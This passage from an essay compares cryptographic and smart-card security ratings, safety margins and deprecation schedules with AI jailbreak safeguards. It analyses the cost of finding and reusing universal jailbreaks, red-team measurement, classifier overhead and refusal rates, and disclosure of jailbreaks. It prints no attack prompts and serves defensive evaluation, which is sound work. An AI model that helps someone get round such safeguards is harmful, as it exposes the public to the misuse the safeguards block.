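Smart cards, the chip cards used for payments and identity documents, have a more detailed rating system based on the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. It measures the "attack potential" an attacker needs. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, assigns separate points for the effort of finding an attack and the effort of repeating it on another card.

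The table gives the lowest and highest levels for the five main factors. The ones in between have intermediate scores.

| Factor | No points | Highest level | Finding | Repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | under an hour | over a month | 5 | 8 |
| Expertise | none | experts in several fields | 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | public | known to a few insiders | 9 | not practical |
| Access | under 10 samples | over 100 samples | 3 | 6 |
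| Equipment | none | several specially made tools | 7 | 8 |

If testers can justify an estimate of more than four months, the scores for time rise to 6 and 10. "Not practical" means the attack would be useless to an attacker, and automatically gives the highest rating. Otherwise, the evaluator adds up the points for finding and repeating the easiest attack. A total of up to 15 earns no rating, 16–20 is Basic, 21–24 Enhanced-Basic, 25–30 Moderate, and 31 or more High. A 2026 presentation by GlobalPlatform, an industry body that sets standards for secure chips, gives the same thresholds.

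Smart-card evaluators score finding an attack separately from repeating it, which the general Common Criteria method doesn't do. They separate the two because the effort an attack takes can change completely once somebody publishes instructions. They assume that a different attacker repeats the attack using a full script from the person who found it. Separate scores would also make the AI Security Institute's times of ten minutes and seven hours easier to compare.

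Here is how the points might work for an invented attack on an AI safeguard, counting each account as one sample:

| Factor | Finding the attack | Points | Repeating it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | three weeks | 3 | half an hour | 0 |
| Expertise | one expert | 5 | none | 0 |
| Knowledge | public | 0 | public | 0 |
| Access | 40 accounts | 2 | one account | 0 |
| Equipment | specialised | 3 | ordinary computer | 2 |
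| Total | | 13 | | 2 |

The total is 15, so the safeguard gets no rating, even though an expert needed three weeks to break it. If finding the attack took experts in several fields more than a month and over 100 accounts, the total would be 20, which is still only Basic. If instead every new user of the original attack had to be an expert, spend several days on it, and use 40 accounts and specialised equipment, repeating it would score 16 and the total would be 29, which is Moderate.

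These scores suggest that developers should make attacks hard to reuse as well as hard to find. In the extreme case where an attacker discovers a master key that all the cards share, ENISA's rules give no points for repeating the attack. A universal jailbreak is much like a master key until the developer fixes the weakness.

ENISA also explains how a quick response can make an attack impractical. If a card contains only its own keys and the issuer cancels them within days of its loss, an attack that takes a week is useless. If the card contains keys for the whole system, an attack may be worthwhile even if it takes a year. Harmful information from a chatbot is more like a key for the whole system, because closing the user's account doesn't make the information useless.

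The points can't be converted into bits. Using an expert to find an attack adds five points, and so does spending more than a month on it instead of less than an hour, but no calculation shows that the two are equally difficult. Specialists agreed on these scores from experience with smart cards, so AI evaluators would need to set their own before ratings like "Basic" and "High" meant much.

The method's rule for "open samples" would be easier to apply to AI. Card makers sometimes give testers these samples, which let them run test software without some of the usual protections. The evaluator scores the attack twice, once as the testers carried it out, with up to nine extra points for the special access, and once as an outsider would have to do it. Normally the lower total counts. AI companies could use a similar rule when they give red teams a model with its classifiers switched off. This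 would make testing faster without assuming that every attacker has the red team's access.

### What these ratings need from AI developers

Safe and smart-card ratings apply to a particular product. Tan points out that a new version of a safe doesn't inherit the old version's UL listing, and he wanted the same rule for software, where small changes can have large effects. ENISA expects testing at the highest level to take roughly one to three person-months. Anthropic replaced the classifier on Fable 5 in under three weeks, so a thorough evaluation could be out of date before the testers finished it. A developer could have one version tested before release, but would have to get it retested after each important change or accept that the rating no longer applied.

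The ratings also need skilled testers who score attacks consistently. For smart cards, manufacturers, laboratories and certification bodies maintain a shared catalogue of attacks, and a developer can challenge the evaluator's scores before the certification body decides. AI developers have capable red teams, and FAR.AI's work is the start of such a catalogue, but developers have no common procedure for settling disagreements about how hard an attack was.

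Ratings for safes work best when tools change slowly. Smart-card evaluators can rely less on slow change. The French testing laboratory CESTI LETI says the state of the art evolves extremely quickly and that powerful attacks aren't necessarily costly. Evaluators cope by revising their tables and attack examples. AI evaluators could do the same, but would probably have to do it more often. For example, a rating from January 2026 could already have been much too high when the AI Security Institute announced its automated attack that February.

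Testers of safes and cards can usually agree on whether an attack succeeded, because they can measure a hole or check an extracted key. Testers of an AI safeguard first have to agree on what counts as harmful help. Agreement on whether an attack succeeded is the hardest condition of safe and card ratings for AI developers to meet, because more money, more testers or more frequent testing would not produce it.

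## Safety margins over the attacker's budget

A safety margin is the gap between the estimated effort the best attack requires and the effort the expected attacker can put in. A safe has such a margin if breaking into it takes longer than the guards take to arrive. Cryptographers keep two kinds of margin. They give a cipher more rounds of scrambling than any known attack can break, and they choose keys that take far more work to find than any attacker can do. AI safeguards have no equivalent of these extra rounds, and their margin over an attacker's budget is usually so small that one discovery could eliminate it.

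### Spare rounds in AES

AES-128 repeats nearly the same scrambling step ten times, and attacks on shortened versions get much harder with each round. *Too Much Crypto* (Aumasson, 2019) collects figures showing that an attack on five rounds takes about 2^16.5 operations and one on six rounds about 2^44. *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* (Nasr and Carlini) reports that the seven-round attack Anthropic announced in July 2026 takes between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4. The sixth round therefore adds about 27 bits to the attacker's work and the seventh about 46, although the attacks also differ in how much data they need. Each round adds only about a tenth to the user's computation.

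The only published attack that finds the key to eight or more rounds of AES-128 is the method that saves about two bits against the full cipher. The best attack on seven rounds took 2^116 operations in 2010, 2^99 in 2013 and takes about 2^90 now. The latest still needs 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, all encrypted under one key. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) calculates that sending them at a terabyte a second would take roughly 20 trillion years.

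Spare rounds give users early warning. If someone broke eight rounds of a ten-round cipher tomorrow, users could start planning a replacement while two rounds remained. An AI safeguard has no comparable series of weaker versions for researchers to break first, so developers may learn that the margin was too small only after it is gone.

### Whether ciphers have too many rounds

Aumasson argues that many of these margins are much too large. Designers choose the number of rounds before a competition in which a successful attack would eliminate their entry, and nobody reduces it after the algorithm becomes a standard. Bertoni, Daemen and colleagues, who designed Keccak, the basis of the hash function SHA-3, raised its number of rounds from 18 to 24 after someone published an attack on the 18-round version that needed 2^1024 operations. They say they already thought 24 was too many, but wanted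 their candidate to survive any foreseeable attack.

| Algorithm | Standard rounds | Rounds reached by attacks | Aumasson's proposal | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 1.1 times |
| ChaCha (a cipher) | 20 | 7 | 8 | 2.5 times |
| SHA-3 | 24 | 6 (collisions) | 10 | 2.4 times |

His main argument is that attacks beyond a certain size are all equally impossible. Nobody can perform 2^200 operations, let alone 2^256, so raising the requirement from one to the other adds no protection. Someone who wants to read a company's messages will also find it far easier to exploit a software bug than to perform 2^90 operations. He proposes calling a cipher "wounded" when an attack takes around 2^100 operations and "broken" at around 2^80, and keeping enough rounds that it never reaches either state.

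One of his illustrations contains a large error. In the January 2020 version of the paper, he imagines an attack on AES-128 that takes 2^100 operations, run on ten billion cores that each test ten billion keys a second. He calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of success would take more than twelve thousand years. It would take about twelve thousand seconds, or less than three and a half hours, because the attacker needs about 2^80 operations and performs 10^20 a second. The attacker would still need about 400 years to be likely to succeed, on far more hardware than anyone owns, so his argument holds, but with a much smaller margin than he thought.

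Ten years earlier, Schneier, in *Another New AES Attack*, had proposed the opposite policy. He wrote that designers should use 2n or 3n rounds if attackers can break n, and he suggested 16 rounds for AES-128. Leichter (2014), in *cryptography Digest, Vol 16, Issue 11*, called this argument very weak, because repeating a step helps only against attacks that the step resists. He gave the example of shifting every letter of a message by 13 places, which is no safer if the sender does it several times. His other example was Skipjack, a cipher with a known weakness at 31 rounds that had remained unbroken for more than 15 years at the full 32.

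The right margin also depends on the design. Bertoni and colleagues defend a 12-round version of Keccak because the best collision attack reaches only six rounds, but they point out that halving AES-128 to five rounds would be unacceptable. Daniel Bernstein, who designed ChaCha, considers eight rounds of it too risky.

Aumasson (2025) reports in *6 years after too much crypto* that no attack has reached any of the reduced versions he proposed. However, the number of operations needed for the best attack on seven rounds of ChaCha fell from 2^238 to 2^148 in those six years, a loss of 90 bits of security, and his version has only one more round. Bernstein's caution seems reasonable for a cipher that people may use for decades. Aumasson's case is stronger for SHA-3, where even ten rounds would leave a margin of four rounds.

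### What attackers can afford

The second kind of margin starts from the attacker's budget. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (1996), by Matt Blaze and six other cryptographers, estimated how long a key then had to be to resist several classes of attacker.

| Attacker | Budget | Key length needed (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Individual hacker | $400 | 50 |
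| Small business | $10,000 | 55 |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | 60 |
| Large company | $10 million | 70 |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 75 |

The agency has 750,000 times as much money as the hacker, which accounts for about 20 of the 25 bits between them. Most of the other bits come from custom chips, which test keys more cheaply but are affordable to design only for the larger attackers. The cryptographers recommended at least 90 bits for new systems, to allow for computing getting cheaper over twenty years.

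ECRYPT, a European network of cryptographers, later repeated the exercise and estimated that a key needed 84 bits to withstand an agency with $300 million to spend. The nine extra bits correspond to about thirteen or fourteen years of doubling every 18 months, the rate Lenstra and Verheul assumed.

AES-128 therefore has a margin of 44 bits over ECRYPT's agency, a factor of about 18 trillion. If the agency secretly had a thousand times the budget, the margin would fall by ten bits to 34. Cryptographers can therefore badly misjudge who is attacking and their budget, and still choose the same key. The margin leaves less room for errors about the mathematics. SIKE fell about 85 bits short of its designers' estimate, and a discovery that weakened AES-128 by the same amount would exceed its margin by almost a factor of two.

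### A novice with less than $30,000

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) makes a similar comparison for a hypothetical AI company. Its attacker is a "novice" with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. That budget falls between those of the small business and the corporate department of 1996. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. A cipher's key length protects against every class of attacker at once, but this safety case leaves out better-funded attackers and assumes that the model can raise the risk only by helping novices.

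The company first measures how hard its safeguards are to evade. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and red teamers try to get answers to as many as they can, in any order. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). For each red teamer, the company draws a curve of requests answered against time spent on evasion. When a real user would have lost their account, red teamers keep theirs, but the company adds to their evasion time the time a separate team needed to get a new account. It then combines the curves and extends them to longer times.

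The next step is to estimate how much time attackers will invest. Clymer and colleagues call this estimate a "willingness to pay" distribution, although it measures time, not dollars. Money matters mainly in the rules for the red team, which may spend as much as a novice could, including on jailbreaks for sale. The company also buys jailbreaks on black markets if their price falls to what a novice might conceivably pay, in effect trying to keep the price above the attacker's budget.

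These estimates go into a formula for the expected harm in a year:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here a is the number of attempts, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how likely a novice is to invest time t, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of that length succeeds. The company calculates the risk with no AI model and with the safeguarded model, and the difference is the "uplift" that the model provides. The safeguards enter by delaying the attacker. If r requests normally take r/Q days, where Q is the number a novice makes per day, and evasion takes another E(r) days, then

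p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q).

The novice reaches the same chance of success as with an unguarded model, but later, and many will have given up by then.

As an invented example, suppose a novice would make three useful requests a day, and evading the safeguards takes one extra day per request. The novice then needs four days to make the requests that would take one day with an unguarded model, so 120 days with the guarded model achieve as much as 30 with the unguarded one. The table assumes that 15 days with the unguarded model give a 0.5% chance of success and that 7 days give no chance.

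| Time the novice will invest | Share of novices | Success with no AI | Success with unguarded model | Success with guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 60 days | 30% | 0.1% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 120 days | 10% | 0.5% | 10% | 2% |
| Average | | 0.08% | 3.7% | 0.35% |

With ten attempts a year, the guarded model adds about 0.027 successful attacks a year, or one every 37 years, while the unguarded model would add 0.36. The company multiplies the first figure by the damage from a successful attack and compares the result with the risk it has decided to accept.

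The result depends heavily on how long attackers persist. If 20% of novices would persist for 120 days and only 50% stopped at 30, the guarded model's uplift would rise by more than half with the same safeguards. A red team can measure evasion time, but the company has to ask experts how long would-be attackers persist. An error of this size hardly affects a cipher with a 44-bit margin, but it could easily take an AI model over its threshold.

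Clymer and colleagues describe their formula as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and accept that some of its assumptions are false. They argue that a company can choose values that overstate the risk. This works for known quantities such as the number of requests. It is harder for the evasion curve, because the company must assume that its red team is at least as good as the novices, but a novice can use a jailbreak found by someone much more skilled than the red team.

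### When a cheaper attack appears

An evaluator who measured a novice's difficulty in dollars could calculate a safety margin by dividing the cost of evading the safeguard by the attacker's budget. Suppose the cheapest known way past one company's safeguard costs $300,000 in expert time and computing, and the cheapest known way past another's costs $3 million. If somebody then publishes a universal jailbreak for each, a novice can get past either one for $300.

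| Situation | Cost to the novice | Cost divided by $30,000 | In bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First safeguard | $300,000 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Second safeguard | $3 million | 100 | 6.6 |
| Either one after publication | $300 | 0.01 | −6.6 |

Publishing a jailbreak replaces the cost of finding it with the much lower cost of reusing it. The cost of reuse doesn't depend on what the jailbreak cost to find, so both safeguards end up costing the same to bypass, and the extra factor of ten adds no protection. In cryptography, a faster processor or a better factoring method divides the cost of breaking a key by some factor, so a key that started with a larger margin keeps a larger one.

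The first two rows are also optimistic by current standards. FAR.AI put the minimum cost of finding a universal jailbreak in the two strongest models it tested at $14,200, which is less than half of the novice's budget. The true cost may be much higher, but the test doesn't establish that either model has any margin.

Clymer and colleagues simulated what happens when a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable threshold, because novices still need time to complete an attack. They assume the company can fix the safeguard or restrict access within one month of seeing the danger, which leaves about two months to notice it. A privately shared jailbreak could stay hidden for longer than that. The simulation also assumes that the release of a jailbreak doesn't tempt more people to attempt an attack.

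The delay protects only against attacks that take a long time. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month is too slow if a jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such threats as an open problem. They also assume that a novice gains nothing from answers beyond a fixed number per day. But someone who expected the company to fix the jailbreak would presumably ask all their questions at once and save the answers.

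On the other hand, a jailbroken model may be less useful than an unguarded one. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 while it answered difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under the other. The simulation treats a jailbroken model as fully unguarded, so it would overstate the risk from either attack. But the AI Security Institute's jailbreaks barely reduced the model's accuracy, so a company shouldn't rely on this effect.

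### What a larger margin costs

A cipher's designer can add a huge safety margin with little extra computation. AES-256 uses 14 rounds instead of the 10 in AES-128, so it takes about 40% more computation. Its key is 128 bits longer, so each doubling of the attacker's work adds only about 0.3% to the user's computation.

The nearest comparison for AI safeguards is a classifier from Cunningham and colleagues that reads requests and answers together. It took about 50% more compute to run than the two separate classifiers it replaced and added perhaps one bit of security, whereas a similar increase in compute added 128 bits for AES.

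Stricter safeguards also refuse more legitimate requests, whereas a longer AES key never causes a computer to reject an honest user's message. After their first prototype proved too strict for everyday use, Sharma and colleagues built a version that added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic. On a service with ten million requests a day, that refusal rate would mean 38,000 more refusals daily.

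Cunningham and colleagues reduced both costs in their 2026 system:

| System | Computing cost | Refusals or flags |
|---|---|---|
| Improved classifiers, 2025 | 23.7% of the cost of running the model | 0.38% more refusals on ordinary traffic |
| One classifier for requests and answers, 2026 | about 50% more than separate classifiers | 0.1% on a public set of chats (by design) |
| Cheap classifier first, then a stronger one | 5.4 times less than the single classifier | 0.1% on the same chats (stronger classifier alone) |
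| Final system, 2026 | over 40 times less than the single classifier | 0.05% flagged on ordinary traffic |

Updating and optimising the large classifier cut its computation to about a third. The two-stage system saves more, because a small classifier reads all the traffic and passes only about a tenth of it to the large one. The small classifier can be oversensitive, since a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal. The final system replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the internal activity that the model already produces, and uses about an eighth as much computation as the two-stage system.

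The fortyfold reduction in computation is relative to the single classifier, so it is about 27-fold relative to the older design. If that design still added 23.7% to the model's computation, the final system would add a little under 1%. This estimate is rough because the systems guarded different models. The 0.05% includes everything the system flagged, so some of it may be real attacks.

The final system was also the hardest to break of those Cunningham and colleagues tested, so better engineering can make a safeguard both stronger and cheaper. But a company that spent the savings on ten more classifiers couldn't predict how much harder attacks would become. Leichter's objection to extra rounds applies to extra classifiers too, since classifiers trained on similar examples may all miss the same jailbreak.

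### Ten times or a hundred times

A company can still use a margin of ten or a hundred to estimate how long a safeguard will last. Suppose outsiders together spend $100,000 a month looking for jailbreaks. If finding one takes $300,000 of effort on average, they will find one about every three months, or about every 30 months if it takes $3 million.

How much this helps depends on how fast the company responds. If it takes a month to notice and fix each jailbreak, the first safeguard works for three months and then fails for one, so it is open 25% of the time. The second is open about 3% of the time. But if the company responded within a week, the first safeguard would be open only about 7% of the time. Responding four times as fast would achieve most of the benefit of a margin ten times as large. It may also be easier, because the company controls its own response but can only guess at the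 cost of the next attack.

This calculation assumes that after each repair, the next jailbreak is as hard to find as the last, and that outsiders keep spending at the same rate. Neither assumption is certain to hold. If one discovery leads to a family of jailbreaks, the average wait is a poor predictor of how soon the next one will be found.

A hundredfold margin is therefore worth having for a hosted model whose developer watches for attacks and can respond quickly. It doesn't justify relying on the safeguard for a fixed number of years, as people do with a key that has 44 bits to spare. If the model's weights are published, the developer can't fix the weakness, so the larger margin only delays the first jailbreak. After that, everyone with a copy of the model can use the jailbreak.

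## Deprecation schedules and expiry dates

A safety margin shrinks as attacks get easier, so a claim about how much effort it takes to break a safeguard should include an expiry date. Cryptographers have long set such dates. NIST announces years ahead that it will withdraw an algorithm or key length, then withdraws it in stages so that users have time to replace it. AI companies could do much the same, because setting a date requires no proof or hardness assumption. Choosing a sensible date is harder, since it depends on how fast attacks are getting easier, and nobody has a good estimate of that for AI safeguards.

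### NIST's four statuses

*Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2024) defines the statuses that NIST gives to algorithms and key lengths. NIST uses "deprecated" for only one stage of withdrawal, although "deprecation" usually means the whole process.

| Status | What users may do |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | encrypt or sign new data |
| Deprecated | encrypt or sign new data, if the data's owner has examined the risk and accepts it |
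| Disallowed | nothing new for the stated purpose |
| Legacy use | decrypt old data or check old signatures |

When NIST disallows a cipher for encrypting, it normally still allows legacy use for decrypting, because people would otherwise lose access to their own files. Forbidding the owner to decrypt an old file wouldn't make it safer, because an attacker may already have a copy. Software should treat the old data as if it had never been protected. Barker and Roginsky recommend telling users that the secrecy may be gone and replacing any passwords or keys the file contained.

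Once a signature scheme is breakable, a forger can sign a document today and date it ten years ago. Software that checks signatures from such a scheme should therefore show a warning, unless other evidence, such as a well-protected log, confirms that the signature is older than the break.

### How earlier withdrawals went

DES became a US standard in 1977, subject to review every five years. This amounted to an expiry date, and the government renewed the standard in 1983, 1988 and 1993. In 1999, a year after the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine broke a DES key, NIST limited DES to older systems. It withdrew the standard in 2005, more than three years after AES became available.

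NIST's key-management guidance of 2005 set expiry dates for whole security levels. Users could rely on 80 bits until the end of 2010 and on 112 bits until the end of 2030, after which they would need 128.

| Protection | Planned end | Actual end | Years from schedule to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES | none before 1999 | 2005 | about 6 |
| 1,024-bit RSA signatures (80 bits) | 2010 | 2013 | about 8 |
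| Two-key triple DES (80 bits) | 2010 | 2015 | about 10 |
| SHA-1 in signatures | 2010 | 2013 | about 8 |
| Three-key triple DES (112 bits) | 2023 | 2023 | about 5 |
| SHA-1 in other uses | 2030 | still to come | about 8, if the date holds |

NIST postponed all the 80-bit expiry dates because too many products still used the old key lengths in 2010. It allowed 80-bit signatures for three more years as "deprecated" and restricted use of two-key triple DES for five more years. It kept the later date for three-key triple DES, which Barker and Roginsky now list as disallowed for encryption.

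The delays seem to have done little harm. Nobody has publicly factored a 1,024-bit RSA key, and researchers produced the first SHA-1 collision in 2017, three years after the extended deadline for signatures. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a three-year delay reduces security by two bits, which is tolerable when the best attack is still far from feasible. An AI safeguard with a total margin of three bits would not have withstood many such delays.

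### From 112 bits to post-quantum schemes

Barker and Roginsky kept the 2005 plan for ciphers and hash functions, which must provide 128 bits from 1 January 2031. For public-key schemes such as RSA, they proposed only to deprecate 112-bit keys then. Quantum computers threaten longer RSA keys too, so users who moved to 128 bits in 2031 would soon have had to move again. Barker and Roginsky preferred a single move to post-quantum schemes, since 112-bit keys didn't appear to be in imminent danger. They added that NIST will require the move to 128 bits if attacks on 112-bit keys become viable.

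In November 2024 NIST published a fuller draft timetable, which would deprecate 112-bit public-key schemes after 2030 and disallow all quantum-vulnerable ones after 2035. *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, 2024) announced the draft on a public mailing list, where the replies pointed out several problems. Mike Gardiner thought it odd that a 128-bit key could be fully acceptable one month and disallowed the next, and asked why NIST didn't deprecate every size earlier. Paulo Barreto noticed that the draft disallowed 112-bit hash functions in 2030 but only deprecated the signatures that use them. Mike Ounsworth objected that NIST had given itself no way to bring the dates forward if quantum computers improved faster than expected.

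NIST published the final version, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), on 27 October 2026. Ivezic (2026) reports in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that this version deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve schemes at all approved key sizes after 2030, which deals with Gardiner's objection. The date for disallowing them is still the end of 2035.

By then the US government had already set earlier dates for its most sensitive systems. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order signed in June, covers systems whose failure would do the most damage. Google has moved faster still. EFF reports that in 2026 the company brought its deadline forward to 2029, citing two new papers that marked a big advance in the technology. Estimates of how many qubits an attacker would need had also been falling quickly.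 Australia aims to complete its transition by 2030, according to GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*.

| Date | Requirement | Who must meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | move to post-quantum cryptography | Google, by its own decision |
| End of 2030 | post-quantum methods for agreeing on keys | priority US federal systems |
| After 2030 | RSA and elliptic-curve schemes deprecated | anyone following NIST standards |
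| End of 2031 | post-quantum signatures | priority US federal systems |
| After 2035 | RSA and elliptic-curve schemes disallowed | anyone following NIST standards |

Replacing key agreement comes before replacing signatures because an eavesdropper can record messages now and decrypt them once a quantum computer can break the encryption, whereas a forger can't forge anything until such a computer exists. Ounsworth thought this understated the urgency of replacing signatures, since some signed documents and software must stay trustworthy for decades.

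These dates may slip as well. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that past transitions took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to its full use. NIST published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024, so by that measure this transition would finish between 2034 and 2044. The US Government Accountability Office examined whether 24 agencies had listed their vulnerable cryptography, assessed what replacing it would cost, and tested post-quantum methods. None had fully done all three. The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026) quotes NIST's admission that the deadlines "leave little margin".

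NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2017, updated August 2026) lists final versions of the three main post-quantum standards, but NIST had still not finalised Barker and Roginsky's revision by April 2026. The December 2025 draft by Barker and Barker removes approval dates from the key-management guidance and refers readers to that revision. Keeping the dates separate is sensible, because NIST can then change a deadline without reopening its tables of key strengths.

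### Cryptographic agility

Withdrawals take so long partly because programmers build particular algorithms deep into products. NIST (2025) defines cryptographic agility as the ability to replace algorithms in software, hardware and infrastructure while preserving security and without interrupting operations. In *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a White House budget-office memorandum, Vought (2026) says that to achieve this, agencies should name the algorithm in a configuration file, so that an administrator can change it without waiting for a new version of the program. Devices should also be able to negotiate which algorithm to use.

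Negotiation makes downgrade attacks possible. If two devices still accept an old algorithm, an attacker may be able to trick them into choosing it. Vought therefore wants administrators to be able to restrict devices to acceptable algorithms. AI models could have the same problem. If a company fixed the safeguard on its newest model but left an older version available with the old safeguard, attackers would use the older version.

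During a changeover, users can run an old and a new scheme together as a hybrid, so that an attacker has to break both. This helps if the new scheme has an undiscovered flaw, as SIKE did. John Mattsson of Ericsson argued on the mailing list that the 2035 deadline made hybrids more necessary because it would force companies to deploy the first post-quantum software available, much of which had serious bugs. Vought calls hybrids an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap".

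A hybrid is meant to ease the transition, but a detail as small as the order of its two schemes can make it hard to change. In some protocols, each scheme produces a secret, and the computer joins the two end to end. NIST's guidance appeared to require the first secret to come from an approved scheme. Russ Housley pointed out that if NIST later withdrew approval from that scheme, everyone would have to change their software again just to swap the order.

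A hosted AI safeguard is easier to replace than most cryptography, because one company runs it and users don't have to install anything. The company could also run an old and a new classifier together for a while and refuse any request that either one flags. An attacker would have to get past both, but this is weaker than a cryptographic hybrid because both classifiers may miss the same attacks. Together they would also refuse more legitimate requests than either would alone.

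### What a schedule for AI safeguards would contain

A useful schedule would start with a precise claim. For example, a company might state that in March 2027 skilled testers needed about $40,000 to find a universal jailbreak for questions about chemical weapons, in a named model version at a named classifier setting. It would also state that nobody should rely on this figure after March 2028. Without an expiry date, the figure could stay in a safety case for years after it stopped being true.

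Some events should force a new test before the expiry date:

| Event | Why the old result may no longer apply |
|---|---|
| The developer changes the model, classifier or refusal threshold | The tested version is no longer the one in use, as with Anthropic's stricter prototype |
| Researchers announce a new kind of attack | Earlier tests could not have included it, as with the AI Security Institute's automated method |
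| Somebody reports or sells a working jailbreak | Reusing it may cost almost nothing |
| The model learns to give more dangerous help | An attacker may be willing to spend more |
| Evaluators find a flaw in the test | The original figure may have been wrong from the start |

The last kind of event, the discovery of a flaw in an evaluation method, is easy to overlook. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute published a case study in which one component of an evaluation undermined claims that a monitor for AI misbehaviour was reliable. A test of a jailbreak classifier could have a similar flaw. The developer would then need a list of every claim that relied on the faulty method, much as agencies need a list of every system that uses RSA.

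The schedule would also need a way for outsiders to report failures. Anyone could use a published jailbreak immediately, so researchers should be able to report one privately, get an answer by a fixed date, and publish the general lesson after the company has fixed the problem. Other companies should probably hear about it too, since the same approach may work on their models. In September 2025, the AI Security Institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre examined how far vulnerability disclosure, the established practice for reporting software flaws, could be adapted to AI safeguards.

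Finally, the developer needs a replacement before the old safeguard fails. Cryptographers try to keep a spare based on a different mathematical problem. Vought describes one of NIST's new signature schemes, SLH-DSA, as a fallback that doesn't depend on lattices, so it should survive a discovery that breaks the lattice-based schemes. It is slower and its signatures are larger, which is acceptable in a spare. An AI company could likewise keep a second classifier that works in a different way. Without one, the company could stop answering questions in the affected field, or answer them only for customers whose identity it had checked.

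NIST's "deprecated" status would need to change for AI. NIST lets the owner of the data decide whether to accept the risk, which is reasonable because the owner would bear much of the loss. If an AI company keeps using a weakened safeguard, most of the danger falls on people who had no say. Deprecating an AI safeguard should therefore bring restrictions from the start, instead of leaving the choice entirely to the developer.

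### What companies and governments already require

Existing rules contain parts of such a schedule. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits companies that sign it to update their report on a model when they have reason to think their case for accepting its risks no longer holds. They must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions that include models whose capabilities, tendencies and uses haven't changed. That exception makes sense for capability tests, but a safeguard can weaken while the model stays the same, because attackers learn. A company relying on the exception would have to notice the weakening without a scheduled update to prompt it.

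California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to review their safety frameworks every year and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the law's definition of an incident mostly covers actual harm, stolen weights that lead to injury, and models that escape or deceive their developers. A working universal jailbreak that nobody has yet used to cause harm wouldn't normally count. Such jailbreaks are the most useful thing to report for deprecation, because the company can still act before they cause harm.

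Under its 2025 scaling policy, Anthropic was to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks quickly enough to prevent a meaningful increase in an attacker's ability to cause a catastrophe. This commitment to repair is arguably more important than an expiry date, but the policy did not specify how long any red-team result would remain valid. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues comes closer to setting an expiry date, because the company keeps testing and must act once its estimate of the risk is about to pass the limit.

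Cryptographic rules are stricter about reporting in one respect. The White House order calls for a proposed rule by March 2027 that would require government contractors to accept reports of missing encryption or unapproved algorithms. An outsider could then report a contractor's outdated cipher before anyone had exploited it.

### How long a claim lasts

Suppose the cost of the cheapest known attack halves every h months. If it costs C today, it will cost C × 2^(−t/h) after t months. A company that needs the cost to stay above T can rely on the safeguard until the two are equal, which happens after

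lifetime = h × log2(C/T).

With C = $40,000, T = $5,000 and h = 4 months, C/T is 8, so the cost has to halve three times to reach T. The claim therefore lasts 12 months. The table shows lifetimes in months for the same T.

| Attack cost halves every | C = $10,000 | C = $40,000 | C = $160,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 4 months | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| 12 months | 12 | 36 | 60 |

Making the safeguard four times as hard to break extends its lifetime only by the time it takes for improved attacks to halve the required effort twice. Halving the rate at which attacks improve would double the lifetime, but a developer has little control over that rate.

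The attacker's budget may also grow. If T doubles every b months, the lifetime becomes log2(C/T) divided by (1/h + 1/b). With b = 24 months, the 12-month claim lasts a little over 10 months. With AES-128's 44-bit margin over ECRYPT's intelligence agency, and Lenstra and Verheul's assumptions about computing costs and budgets, the same formula gives a lifetime of about 57 years. Cryptographers can tolerate a few years of delay because they start with such a large margin.

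The rule is hard to apply in practice because nobody knows h. The AI Security Institute's jailbreak times don't reveal it because they come from different systems. To measure h, an evaluator would have to keep one safeguard unchanged and attack it again every few months with the newest methods. FAR.AI has promised to update its leaderboard with each major release, but that would help only if FAR.AI also re-tested the old models.

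The measurements would also have to be much more accurate than current ones. Suppose the measured attack cost falls from $40,000 to $20,000 in four months, suggesting that h is four months. If each figure could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the real cost might have fallen from $80,000 to $10,000, which would make h 1.3 months. Or it might have risen from $20,000 to $40,000, in which case there would be no expiry date. FAR.AI's cost estimates for Grok's cyber safeguards differed by more than five bits depending on the method. If h is four months, that difference would move the expiry date by more than 20 months.

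C is also only an upper bound, so the safeguard may expire before the calculated date, or may have expired already. That date is best read as the latest one a company could defend, given its value for h.

### Sudden breaks

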